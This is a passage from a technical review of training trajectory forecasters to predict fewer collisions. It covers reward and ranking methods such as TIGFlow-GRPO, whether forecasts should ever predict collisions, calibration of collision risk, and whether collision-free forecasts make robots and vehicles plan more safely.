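A further test casts doubt on the value of the collision term. With $\lambda=0$, which ranks scenes by final error alone, QCNet's collision rate fell to 6.02 per thousand, slightly lower than with the term, but the weighted rate was slightly higher, at 1.30 instead of 1.23. The final error was 1.381 m without the term. With the term, it was 1.375 m in the main results but 1.366 m in the table for this test. QCNet's improvement therefore seems to come mostly from training on a ranking of whole scenes, which could be done without a safety objective. The corridor example shows how ranking by final error alone can fail, but symmetrical choices like Ana's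 and Ben's are probably less common in traffic, where lanes and priority rules settle many encounters.

### Why not minimise the cost directly?

The cost $C_k$ has a gradient, so a forecaster could also train on it directly. Azevedo and colleagues fine-tuned on it alone and got degenerate predictions whose paths collapsed onto the road users. They give no figures or explanation.

A likely cause is that the formula can give a lower cost to standing still than to a slight collision. If everyone stays where they are, nobody collides, and the only cost is the final error, which is 30 for a car that really drove 30 m. If the car drives on and overlaps slightly with another vehicle, with $R_k=0.1$, the cost is at least 100. The cost also ignores the shape of a path before its last point. Ranking is less exposed to this problem because it compares only the futures that the forecaster has generated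 and doesn't follow the cost's gradient towards new ones.

Other collision penalties have succeeded with much smaller weights and alongside a loss on the whole recorded path, so this result doesn't show that such penalties fail in general. The researchers didn't test that combination, and objected to it mainly because it would have to be adapted to each forecaster's own loss.

### Comparing futures within a group

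TIGFlow-GRPO, by Jing and colleagues, applies reward-based training to pedestrian trajectory prediction. GRPO, or *group relative policy optimisation*, is another method from language models. It scores several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Training begins with ordinary flow matching on recorded paths. The network includes a module called TIG-GAT, which selects relevant neighbours within a person's 120-degree field of view. A flow-matching model normally turns the same starting noise into the same future every time, which leaves nothing to compare. In the second stage, the researchers therefore add fresh noise at every generation step:

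$$y_{s+\Delta s}=\mu_\theta(y_s)+\sigma_s\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the position the network moves to before the noise is added. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is known and training can raise or lower it. The model generates four futures from the same starting noise and gives each a reward $R_g$, which it converts into an *advantage*:

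$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)} .$$

Here is an invented group for Ana and Ben, with a mean reward of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

| Generated future | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| They pass on opposite sides | −0.1 | +1.13 |
| They pass on opposite sides, but Ana brushes the wall | −0.2 | +0.85 |
| Both go south | −0.8 | −0.85 |
| Both go north | −0.9 | −1.13 |

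Training makes the first two futures more likely and the last two less likely. It keeps updates small by limiting how much each one can gain from changing a step's probability. It also penalises the squared distance between $\mu_\theta$ and the position that a frozen copy of the pretrained model outputs.

Subtracting the average reward reduces the noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimates. In the earlier example, if half of all scenes contain a collision and the expected reward is subtracted, safe and colliding scenes both contribute −0.25 to the gradient, so the noise disappears. Subtraction helps less when collisions are rare. At a collision rate of 1%, 96% of groups of four scenes contain no collision.

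Advantages also hide how good or bad a group is overall. If all four futures collide, with rewards of −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.7, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely. Four safe futures with rewards of −0.010, −0.010, −0.010 and −0.008 get the same advantages, so a trivial difference can count as much as a severe one. (The actual formula adds a small constant to the denominator, which softens this effect.)

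### What TIGFlow-GRPO rewards

The reward is a weighted sum of terms for social behaviour, obstacles, accuracy and smoothness. The paper doesn't give the weights or define the accuracy and smoothness terms, but the accuracy term presumably compares the predicted path with the recorded one.

The social term depends on where a neighbour is relative to the person's direction of movement. It penalises closeness to someone straight ahead. For someone to the side, it penalises both coming too close and moving away too fast. For someone behind, it mildly penalises moving away too fast, but not closeness. The term doesn't apply to a person who is standing still, because they have no direction of movement, but it can still penalise someone else for walking towards them.

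This design can also miss head-on collisions between frames. If the minimum distance ahead is half a metre, Ana and Ben get no penalty for closeness when they are 0.52 m apart in one frame and have walked through each other by the next frame.

For obstacles, the reward uses a map that gives the distance $d_t$ from each point to the nearest obstacle's edge. With a safety margin $\delta$, it is

$$r_{\text{map}}=-\max\Big(0,\;\frac1T\sum_{t}\max(0,\delta-d_t)^2-q\Big).$$

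The allowance $q$ is the same average calculated for the person's observed past, so someone who has been walking close to a wall can keep doing so without penalty. With a margin of 0.5 m, a past path 0.3 m from the wall gives an allowance of 0.04. A future path at the same distance has no penalty, while one 0.1 m from the wall has a penalty of 0.12.

The allowance can also leave an infeasible path unpenalized. If the distance is negative inside an obstacle, as in an ordinary signed distance map, one step 0.1 m inside a wall adds 0.36 to the sum, or 0.03 when averaged over 12 steps. This is less than the allowance, so the path has no penalty if the other 11 steps are clear of the wall.

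### Does the reward reduce collisions?

Jing and colleagues compare TIGFlow-GRPO mainly with MoFlow, a similar flow-matching model without reward training. The table gives collision rates over the full 4.8 seconds.

| Data | MoFlow | TIGFlow-GRPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 5.6% | 5.2% | 8% |
| HOTEL | 9.6% | 5.0% | 49% |
| UNIV | 19.7% | 16.6% | 16% |
| ZARA1 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 35% |
| ZARA2 | 16.5% | 12.0% | 27% |
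| Stanford Drone Dataset | 19.7% | 12.3% | 38% |

On average, the collision rate fell by 27% across the five ETH/UCY scenes. The paper doesn't give the distance that counts as a collision or the collision rate in the recorded paths, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining collisions are excessive. The Stanford rates are many times higher than those Liu and colleagues found for other recent forecasters on the same dataset, which suggests a much larger distance threshold or a different way of counting collisions.

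Accuracy improved slightly. The best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY was 0.20 m, compared with 0.21 m for MoFlow, and the FDE was 0.31 m instead of 0.34 m. On the Stanford data, the ADE fell from 7.63 to 7.37 pixels and the FDE from 12.25 to 11.67.

Jing and colleagues credit the reward training with suppressing collision-prone samples. But TIGFlow-GRPO also adds the TIG-GAT module, and the ablations measure only displacement errors in the sparse ETH scene.

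| Version | Best-of-20 ADE | ADE of all 20 | FDE of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.391 m | 1.300 m | 2.718 m |
| No reward training | 0.394 m | 1.328 m | 2.855 m |
| Reward training without the social term | 0.401 m | 1.316 m | 2.745 m |
| Reward training without the map term | 0.398 m | 1.301 m | 2.719 m |
| No TIG-GAT module | 0.404 m | 1.494 m | 3.103 m |

Reward training lowered the average ADE by 2%, while the module lowered it by 13%. The version with reward training but no module has average errors almost identical to MoFlow's 1.49 m and 3.10 m. In this scene, most of the accuracy gain over MoFlow appears to come from the module, and most of the reduction in collisions may too. A collision rate for the version without reward training would show whether it does.

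Rewards without a safety term can also coincide with fewer collisions. Lee and colleagues' forecaster, MoRE, is a language model that predicts coordinates as text. Its reward measures closeness to the recorded path and agreement with five existing forecasters, including Social-STGCNN, GP-Graph and SingularTrajectory. The researchers note that this reward doesn't directly enforce physical constraints, yet they report a lower collision rate on ETH/UCY and a drop in ADE from 0.22 m to 0.20 m. As with QCNet, a lower collision rate after training doesn't prove that a safety term caused it.

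### What each method requires

| Method | Required for training | Collisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCritic | A collision checker, and a generator with a gradient | 40% fewer than SoPhie | ADE 5% lower with the critic |
| SimPO ranking, QCNet | A ranking, and a probability for each future | 27% fewer after training | Final error 1% higher |
| TIGFlow-GRPO, ETH/UCY | A reward, and random steps with known probabilities | 27% fewer than MoFlow | ADE 0.01 m lower than MoFlow's |

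Of the three, only the preference-ranking study compares the same model before and after training. That study forecast vehicles, however, and applying its method to pedestrians would take some work because many pedestrian forecasters draw 20 samples without giving them different probabilities. TIGFlow-GRPO's random steps provide probabilities that a ranking loss might use.

Critics and rewards are most useful when a rule has no gradient or exists only as human judgement. Distances between people and obstacles do have gradients, and most parts of TIGFlow-GRPO's social and map rewards are smooth functions of these distances. Those parts could therefore have gone directly into the loss, but the paper doesn't test this simpler alternative.

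### Several training methods on one model

*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by applying four kinds of further training to the same vehicle model. The model generates 32 eight-second futures for two to eight road users. The reinforcement learning methods used a reward of −1 for hitting another road user or the edge of the road, and 0 otherwise.

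| Further training | Collisions | Off-road | ADE of all 32 | Best-of-32 ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 15.3% | 2.82 m | 1.32 m |
| Imitation of difficult scenes | 12.3% | 15.2% | 2.84 m | 1.33 m |
| REINFORCE | 8.7% | 11.3% | 2.85 m | 2.12 m |
| Advantage actor-critic (A2C) | 7.5% | 10.7% | 2.77 m | 2.01 m |
| GRPO | 9.3% | 12.0% | 2.59 m | 1.46 m |

The imitation method, which trained the model further on recorded paths from scenes where it had predicted collisions, changed almost nothing. All three reward methods reduced collisions, by 25% to 40%. Since every method used the same model and pretraining, this is the strongest evidence here that a safety reward itself makes a difference.

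A2C also trains a critic, but uses it differently from SafeCritic. The critic estimates the expected reward in a given situation, and A2C subtracts that estimate from the actual reward to reduce noise. No gradient passes from the critic's score into the generated path.

REINFORCE and A2C reduced predicted collisions partly by making the predicted futures more alike. Their average errors hardly changed, but their best-of-32 errors rose by 61% and 52% respectively. In one example scene, the original model spread a vehicle's predicted end points widely, while the models trained with these two methods concentrated them in a small area. Predictions with so little variety are more likely to miss what a road user actually does.

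GRPO kept more of the variety, and its best-of-32 error rose by only 11%. However, Wang and colleagues gave only GRPO a penalty for departing from the pretrained model and a bonus for varied behaviour. Those two terms may explain its advantage better than its comparison within groups does.

Generating more futures with the original model and discarding the unsafe ones reduced the off-road rate to 5.2%, lower than any of the retrained models, but lowered the collision rate only to 11.5%. Generating 32 futures for a scene also took 7.6 seconds instead of 0.7. Reward training prevented more collisions and adds no such delay, because the extra computation happens before the forecaster is used.

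## Should a forecaster ever predict a collision?

A forecaster should predict a collision whenever one is likely enough to matter. People do brush past each other, bump into each other and get hit by vehicles, and a forecast should describe what will happen. A safety objective makes all such events less likely in the forecast, including those that would really happen. Van der Heiden and colleagues, who built SafeCritic to reduce predicted collisions, write that a model should generate collisions where they are likely. But their critic gives the highest reward when there are fewest collisions, so it discourages likely collisions too.

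This objection is weaker against current forecasters than it is in principle, because they predict far too many collisions. A penalty that removes the surplus improves the forecast. The penalty does harm if it pushes the predicted chance of a collision in some scene below the true chance, which can't be detected from an overall collision rate.

### Three possible targets

A forecaster could aim to predict no collisions, to match the overall rate at which people collide, or to give the right probability of a collision in each scene. Suppose 1,000 pairs of people meet, 900 of them in an open square, where the chance of a collision is 0.1%, and 100 at a blind corner, where it is 2%. On average, 2.9 pairs collide, a rate of 0.29%.

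| Target | Forecast, square | Forecast, corner | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0% | 0% | 0.00290 | infinite |
| Human collision rate | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.00289 | 0.0198 |
| Right probability in each scene | 0.1% | 2% | 0.00286 | 0.0169 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a collision and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. *Log loss* is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, but the three forecasts have nearly the same Brier score because collisions are so rare.

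The forecast that gives 0.29% everywhere is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a particular probability happen that often. It is still useless as a warning because it gives the corner and the square the same probability. A useful forecast has to be calibrated and also give dangerous scenes a higher probability than safe ones.

### How a penalty changes a 2% risk

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a future $y$ under the reference model (the forecaster before reward training), $r(y)$ the reward and $b$ the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from that model. Training then maximises

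$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p'}[r(y)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\Vert\,p)$$

over all possible forecasts $p'$. The best solution has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives for language models:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If every collision has a reward of $-c$ and every other future a reward of 0, the odds of a collision shrink by the same factor in every scene:

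$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{-c/b},$$

where $q$ is the chance of a collision before reward training and $q^*$ the chance after it. Suppose the reference model correctly gives the blind corner a 2% chance, and the penalty is $c=3b$. The factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the forecast chance falls to 0.1%. That is about twenty times too low, in exactly the scene where a warning matters.

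If each of 20 generated futures independently has a 2% chance of containing a collision, 33% of forecasts will include at least one. With a 0.1% chance, only 2% will. Excluding colliding futures altogether is the limiting case of an infinite collision penalty, and it means the forecaster can never warn of a collision.

In this ideal case, all odds shrink by the same factor, so the corner still ranks above the square, and a planner given this factor could multiply the odds by 20 to recover the original risk. But it would need about 1,000 generated futures to get even one collision at the corner. The formula also describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that methods such as GRPO optimise only an approximation of this objective. A penalty that varies with the severity of the overlap would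 also shrink the odds by different amounts in different scenes.

### Are the predicted collisions errors or warnings?

The calculation assumed that the reference model was right, but current forecasters predict too many collisions. AgentFormer predicts about twelve for every recorded one, so at least eleven of the twelve are excess. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a collision where the true chance is 2%, a penalty of $3b$ lowers the forecast to 1.2%, which is much closer to the truth. This is a good reason to use a safety objective for as long as forecasters overpredict collisions.

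Reward training in practice also seems to have been milder than in the example. Jing and colleagues report average collision rates of 8.7% for MoFlow and 6.5% for TIGFlow-GRPO over six datasets and four forecast lengths. A plain collision penalty of about $b/3$ would be enough to reduce the odds of a collision by that much.

Showing that the remaining collisions are in the right places is harder. Van der Heiden and colleagues say that SafeCritic's remaining collisions "strongly correlate with ground truth", and conclude that the model learns to anticipate collisions. Their evidence is the total number of predicted and ground-truth collisions in each of three recordings. The correlation between these totals is 0.99, but it is based on only three points, and matching totals don't show that the model predicted collisions for the right people at the right moment. A proper test would compare the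 predicted chance of a collision with the outcome in each scene.

A designer could also tune the penalty until the forecaster matches the recorded collision rate. If everyone in the UNIV scene had the same chance of colliding, a penalty of about $2.5b$ would bring AgentFormer's 20.4% down to the recorded 2.1%. But a single penalty can't correct different errors in different scenes. Suppose the reference model gives a 10% chance in the open square and 12% at the blind corner. A penalty of about $3.7b$ brings the overall rate to exactly 0.29%, but the forecast is then 0.28% in the square, nearly three times too high, and 0.35% at the corner, nearly six times too low. The recorded rate is also a doubtful target, since many recorded "collisions" are friends walking close together or tracking errors.

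A more promising reply is that training could penalise contact between two pedestrians, which is rarely serious, and let the forecaster learn about contact with vehicles from the data. This would avoid suppressing the most important warnings, but the data would contain few examples of vehicle contact. The UCY recordings, for instance, label only pedestrians, and no ordinary dataset contains many people being hit by cars.

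Penalizing one of the two kinds of contact can also make the other more likely. Suppose Ana and Ben meet on a narrow pavement. They squeeze past each other and touch in 30% of cases, one of them waits in 60%, and one steps into the road in 10%. A penalty of $3b$ on touching lowers its probability to 2%, and the other two outcomes share the difference in proportion to their original probabilities. The chance that somebody steps into the road rises to 14%, although the penalty applies only to touching.

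Still, this reply is the best of the three for a vehicle that calculates its own collision risk. If the forecaster gives the right probability that a person will be in the road, the vehicle can check whether its own path leads there, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict the collision itself.

### Samples that were never meant to occur together

A related objection is that many supposedly predicted collisions result only from how samples are paired. If a forecaster draws Ana's and Ben's futures separately, her seventh sample and his seventh sample have only their index in common, so a collision between them doesn't show what the forecaster predicts for the pair.

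The objection holds for forecasters that really are marginal. It doesn't apply to most published collision rates because, as Weng and colleagues point out, most methods generate everyone's future together to model interactions. An easy check for a particular model is to shuffle each person's samples independently. If the collision rate stays the same, the sample numbering probably carries no information about who avoids whom.

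Where the objection does hold, it is also a reason not to add a collision penalty. Let $\alpha$ be the forecast chance that Ana takes the north side of the corridor and $\beta$ the chance that Ben does. With separate draws, they end up on the same side with probability

$$\alpha\beta+(1-\alpha)(1-\beta).$$

The predicted probability of a collision is zero only if the forecast is certain that one pedestrian will go north and the other south. The penalty can therefore eliminate predicted collisions only by replacing two correct 50% forecasts with forecasts that are wrongly certain.

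Some systems combine separate forecasts on purpose. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) gives the user and each nearby object a Gaussian distribution that widens over time, and computes the chance of a collision from the overlap between them. The overlap doesn't account for avoidance, so the method afterwards applies an "escape rate", which represents how likely people are to avoid the collision.

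Ignoring the relation between people can also make the risk look too small. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, treat pedestrians as independent once the forecast is given, and combine their probabilities $P_i$ of occupying a place as

$$1-\prod_i(1-P_i).$$

For a robot using the north side of the corridor, this formula gives a 75% chance that Ana or Ben is in the way. The true chance is 100%, because they always choose opposite sides. A planner that has to avoid several people at once therefore needs a joint forecast, and counting collisions within a scene is fair for that purpose.

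### The freezing robot

Robotics researchers have long debated how far a robot may rely on people to make way. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once a crowd is complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

One cause of freezing is uncertainty. If the forecast for each person spreads out over time, the possible positions soon cover the whole floor. But Trautman and Patel explain in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that better forecasts don't always help. Even a robot that knew everyone's future path exactly could still find no gap in a dense crowd if people didn't adjust their paths for it. People get through because others move a little to let them pass. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian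 Crowds* (2018) repeats this argument. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method for steering around places where a robot might freeze, but acknowledges that freezing can't be ruled out without human cooperation.

One remedy is to predict how people will react to each path the robot might take. Trautman and Patel warn against assuming that everyone will give way, since the robot would then act as if it controlled the crowd and become "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". They instead propose a joint distribution in which the robot is one more member of the crowd and everyone adjusts to one another. Their model, called *interacting Gaussian processes*, gives each person a distribution over smooth paths and links these distributions with an interaction term.

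Trautman (2013) studied cooperative planning with a robot in a Caltech dining hall in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. In the published comparison, a planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while the cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that the noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

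That overstates the difference, because the cooperative planner had more of its runs in thin crowds. Reweighting its results to match the noncooperative planner's mix of crowd densities gives an unsafe share of about 32%, which is half the noncooperative planner's 63% rather than a third. Cooperation still made a large difference at moderate densities, but in the two densest groups, all five cooperative runs and 15 of the 16 noncooperative runs were unsafe.

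### Forecasts that assume people will make way

A safety objective that covers the robot as well as the pedestrians can build in the assumption that Trautman and Patel warn against. Wu and Yu (2026), in *JPPD*, generate the robot's path and everybody else's in a single diffusion model and guide the result with a safety cost $U$. They show that, under idealised conditions, this samples from

$$p(Y)\,e^{-\lambda U(Y)},$$

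which is the same formula as for reward training, with $-\lambda U$ in place of $r/b$. Here $Y$ contains the pedestrians' paths as well as the robot's. The model can therefore lower the cost by moving the robot away from a pedestrian or by predicting that the pedestrian will step aside.

How the pedestrian and the robot share the avoidance depends on the uncertainty in their forecasts. If both forecasts are Gaussian and the cost function has a constant slope, the formula shifts each predicted position in proportion to its variance. With a standard deviation of 0.4 m for the pedestrian and 0.2 m for the robot, the pedestrian's predicted position shifts four times as far as the robot's. But an uncertain forecast doesn't mean the person is willing to make way. Someone wandering along with a phone is hard to predict and may not notice the robot. Trautman and Patel describe a related weakness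 in their own model, which also uses variance to represent people's flexibility.

In simulation, at least, Wu and Yu found no sign that the robot forced people out of its way. Pedestrians and other road users deviated from their paths by 0.24 m on average, compared with 0.42 m when the robot predicted first and planned afterwards. But simulated people follow programmed rules, and Wu and Yu checked their forecasts of them only with ADE and FDE. They call these errors a calibration diagnostic, although the errors measure distance and don't show whether the predicted probabilities are right.

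Even a forecaster trained without a safety objective can become overconfident that road users will avoid a collision. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulated a robot car and a human-driven car, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is moving at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first, but the robot car plans to accelerate hard.

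When a robot car plans to accelerate, a model trained on pairs of human drivers predicts that the human in the other car will always yield and that the cars will never collide. Human drivers rarely accelerate like that unless the other car is already slowing down, so the model treats the plan as evidence that the human will yield. But the robot car accelerates whatever the human does. When Tang and colleagues simulated this, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted.

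Their remedy is to predict what happens if the robot carries out its plan, rather than what usually happens when a car is seen moving that way. In such a forecast, a person's early movements can't depend on what the robot does later, which gives a test for overconfidence that needs only recorded data. The example involves cars, but a forecaster could make the same mistake with a pedestrian who steps back only after noticing that a vehicle isn't going to stop.

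### Checking the probabilities

Recent work on calibration mostly checks predictions of where individual people will be. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tested forecasters that output a Gaussian for each future position. An ellipse of three standard deviations should contain the true position 99% of the time. For Social LSTM trained with its usual likelihood loss, the ellipse contained it 89% of the time on average and only 82% in the ETH scene.

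Training the same network to match the theoretical distribution of errors raised the average to 94%. Calibration transfers poorly to new places, though. For DSTIGCN, a newer forecaster, the average gap between stated and actual coverage with the new loss was 5.6 percentage points when training and test data came from the same scenes, and 15.2 points when the test scene was new. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) instead calibrates a diffusion forecaster separately for each future step.

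Correct probabilities for each person don't guarantee a correct collision probability, as the corridor example shows. Serfling and colleagues therefore scored the collision probability itself. They simulated a robot in a corridor with pedestrians who followed the Social Force model, and deliberately made the forecasts and the robot's estimate of its own position too confident or too cautious. These are the results for the densest crowd.

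| Pedestrian forecast | Robot's own position | Predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too confident | Too confident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Too confident | Too cautious | 0.04% | 5.3% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
| Too cautious | Too confident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Too cautious | Too cautious | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

With both estimates too confident, the predicted risk was about fifty times too low, an even larger error than in the blind-corner example. Log loss exposes it much more clearly than the Brier score does. The cautious forecasts also understated the risk, if less severely, and making both estimates cautious halved the predicted risk instead of raising it. Serfling and colleagues call this *probability dilution*. When the possible positions spread over a large area, the chance of a collision at any one place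 becomes small, and the planner takes a crowded corridor for a safe one. (A "collision" here means that the centres of robot and person were less than 0.8 m apart, so many of these would be close passes in reality.)

The same check would be difficult with recorded pedestrians. At a collision rate of 0.29%, 10,000 encounters contain about 29 collisions, too few to compare many kinds of scene. Near misses are more common and could be used instead, provided that a forecaster that gets the probability of a near miss right also gets the probability of a collision right.

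## Do collision-free forecasts make the vehicle or robot that uses them safer?

A brief search found no direct test of whether collision-free forecasts make a vehicle or robot safer, though one may exist. Such a test would involve training one forecaster with and without a safety objective, connecting both versions to the same planner, and counting how often the vehicle or robot hits somebody.

Many studies support the claim that displacement error is a poor guide to safe driving. We need separate evidence that vehicles drive more safely when forecast pedestrians collide less with each other, because collision rate might be a poor guide too.

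### What a forecast collision does to a plan

Several papers assume that collision-free forecasts make the vehicle or robot that uses them safer. *ScePT* (2022) lists compatibility between predicted paths as a feature that planners need. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) argues similarly for collision-free joint predictions, and Konstantinidis and colleagues write that separate predictions often lead to "sub-optimal planning decisions". *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) cites safer planning as a reason to want good forecasts.

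The corridor example shows how they could be right. If the forecaster samples Ana's and Ben's paths separately, a quarter of its scenes wrongly show the south side as free, and a robot whose planner relies on one of these scenes drives into somebody.

In other cases, removing the collision changes little. Suppose Ana and Ben cross a road side by side with their centres 0.6 m apart, but the forecast puts them 0.1 m apart. If their shoulders are 0.45 m wide, they take up 1.05 m of the road, but the forecast shows 0.55 m. A collision penalty that stops acting at 0.2 m widens this to 0.65 m. The collision rate falls to zero, but the forecast is still 0.4 m too narrow, and the car should stop for them with either forecast. If the forecast has them overlapping on the far side of a square instead, the overlap doesn't affect the car's plan. The collision rate counts all of these cases equally.

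### Errors in forecasts of other road users

Two forecasts with the same error can have very different consequences. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, simulated a vehicle with an oncoming road user. In one forecast the road user veered into the vehicle's path, and in the second it steered away. Both forecasts had an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15.

To tell them apart, Ivanovic and Pavone estimated a planning cost from 64 simulated runs and calculated how strongly it reacts to a change in the forecast position. This sensitivity $g$ was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the path, 0.21 for the harmless one and 0.57 for the road user's true path. For a single road user, their planning-informed error is

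$$\mathrm{piADE}=\big(1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}})\big)\,\mathrm{ADE}.$$

The weight is 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. (The paper describes the first score as 25% higher, but it is 33% higher, and the second is 25% lower.)

This weighting adds a penalty only for false alarms. If a person steps in front of the vehicle when the forecast was that they would stay on the pavement, $g_{\text{true}}$ is larger than $g_{\text{forecast}}$. The weight is then 1, so the dangerous mistake counts no more than a harmless one. Ivanovic and Pavone present the metric as a proof of concept and allow for other weightings.

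*Beelines* (Shridhar, Ma and colleagues, 2020), from Uber's self-driving group, presents a metric that does measure the danger forecasts miss. The metric covers a large set of paths that the vehicle could take. Its safety score measures how often the vehicle would reach a person's actual position when no forecast would have made it stop first. A separate comfort score measures how much free space the forecasts block needlessly.

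One test of the safety score used 99 real scenes with unpredictable pedestrians or cyclists and a forecaster deliberately weakened by shortening its predicted paths. In simulation, 18 scenes had unsafe outcomes, involving 27 road users. Four of the ten road users with the worst safety scores were among those 27, a clearly higher share than ranking by displacement error produced. Among pedestrians and cyclists, a pedestrian who stepped into the street when the forecaster had not predicted it ranked 9th by the safety score and 120th by displacement error. A cyclist who rode off the road, away from the vehicle, ranked 108th by the safety score and 3rd by displacement error. Shortened paths probably miss people more often than they raise false alarms, so the test suits a metric that detects missed people.

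### Forecasters connected to planners

Metrics like these estimate how forecasts affect driving, while a *closed-loop* test measures the effect by letting a simulated vehicle act on the forecasts. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight forecasters with two planners in simulated mixed traffic, with 50 scenes per forecaster in each experiment. ADE on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with their driving score, which averages safety, speed and comfort. With the more sophisticated planner, larger errors went with slightly higher driving scores, though not significantly.

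ADE measured while the vehicle was driving was a much better guide. A forecast affects what the vehicle does, which affects what the people around it do, so each forecaster faces different situations. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch to this effect with the simpler planner and 70% with the other.

Computing time also affected driving scores. With the simulation running in real time, a constant-velocity forecaster that takes a millisecond scored 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural network that uses a map and takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. When the planner had thirty times as long, the constant-velocity forecaster scored 0.761 and LaneGCN scored 0.742.

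The experiment doesn't support the idea that forecasts that model interactions between road users lead to better driving. Social LSTM, which models these interactions, scored 0.649 in real time and 0.733 with the longest planning time, while a similar network that ignores other road users scored 0.644 and 0.766. This evidence is weak because Social LSTM is slightly slower and Tran and colleagues don't report collisions among the forecast road users.

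*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing that idea. It tested two planners with forecasts from several models and also with the true futures of the other road users. One planner considers only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a *contingency planner*, keeps backup plans for several possible futures. The table shows the share of 50 interactive driving scenes in which the vehicle caused a collision.

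| Forecast | Single-path planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| True futures | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini (86% fewer parameters) | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 14% | 6% |
| Constant speed or simple variations | 18% | 4% |

The true futures contain no more collisions than reality, but the single-path planner still had a collision in six of the 50 scenes when it used them as forecasts. The contingency planner had a collision in only one. With the contingency planner, replacing a neural network's forecasts with the true futures would have prevented at most three collisions, so the planner mattered more than the forecaster here. However, each scene counts for 2% of the results, which is too coarse to rank the forecasters. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the vehicle.

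Forecasts mattered more in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024), which simulated a robot among pedestrians. Collisions fell almost to zero when the planner's forecasts came from the same Social Force model that moved the pedestrians, so wrong forecasts had caused most of the earlier collisions. Because Social Force includes avoidance, the new forecasts may have been more consistent with each other as well as more accurate, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

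The largest of these studies, *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), tested three neural forecasters with one planner on 9,059 driving scenarios. Larger forecast errors went with better driving, with a correlation of 0.34 to 0.40 between ADE and a score for safety, comfort and efficiency. The correlation seems to be across scenarios rather than forecasters, so it is hard to interpret. In fast, flowing traffic, positions are harder to predict and the vehicle makes good progress, which could produce the correlation by itself. The correlation between ADE and collisions was close to zero, from −0.12 to −0.02.

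Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards varied forecasts in critical scenes and accurate ones in simple scenes. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.18 to 0.27. If variety helps a planner in dangerous scenes, a safety objective could do harm by making the forecasts more alike, as some reward training does. But the evidence on variety is inconsistent, since its own correlation with the driving score was 0.61 for one forecaster and −0.59 for the other two.

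### Errors in the vehicle's own plan

Other studies examine networks that plan the vehicle's own path. Here, displacement error is the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took in the same situation. These studies test whether a planned path close to the recorded one is safe, but they don't test pedestrian forecasts.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents FluidTest, which checks whether a planned path adds a danger that the human driver's path did not have. Human annotators compare the two paths, and AI models then assign any danger to one of 32 types based on California's driver handbook. People review the unclear cases. The table gives results for three planners in 151 difficult scenes.

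| Planner | ADE | Paths with an added threat | Paths with a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner closest to the human path added threats most often. For any one planner, larger displacements went with more threats, but the relation was weaker when Sun and colleagues compared different planners. The three planners' errors differ by only 7%, so this comparison can't establish that lower error means more danger. Also, many of the threats are poor driving rather than likely crashes.

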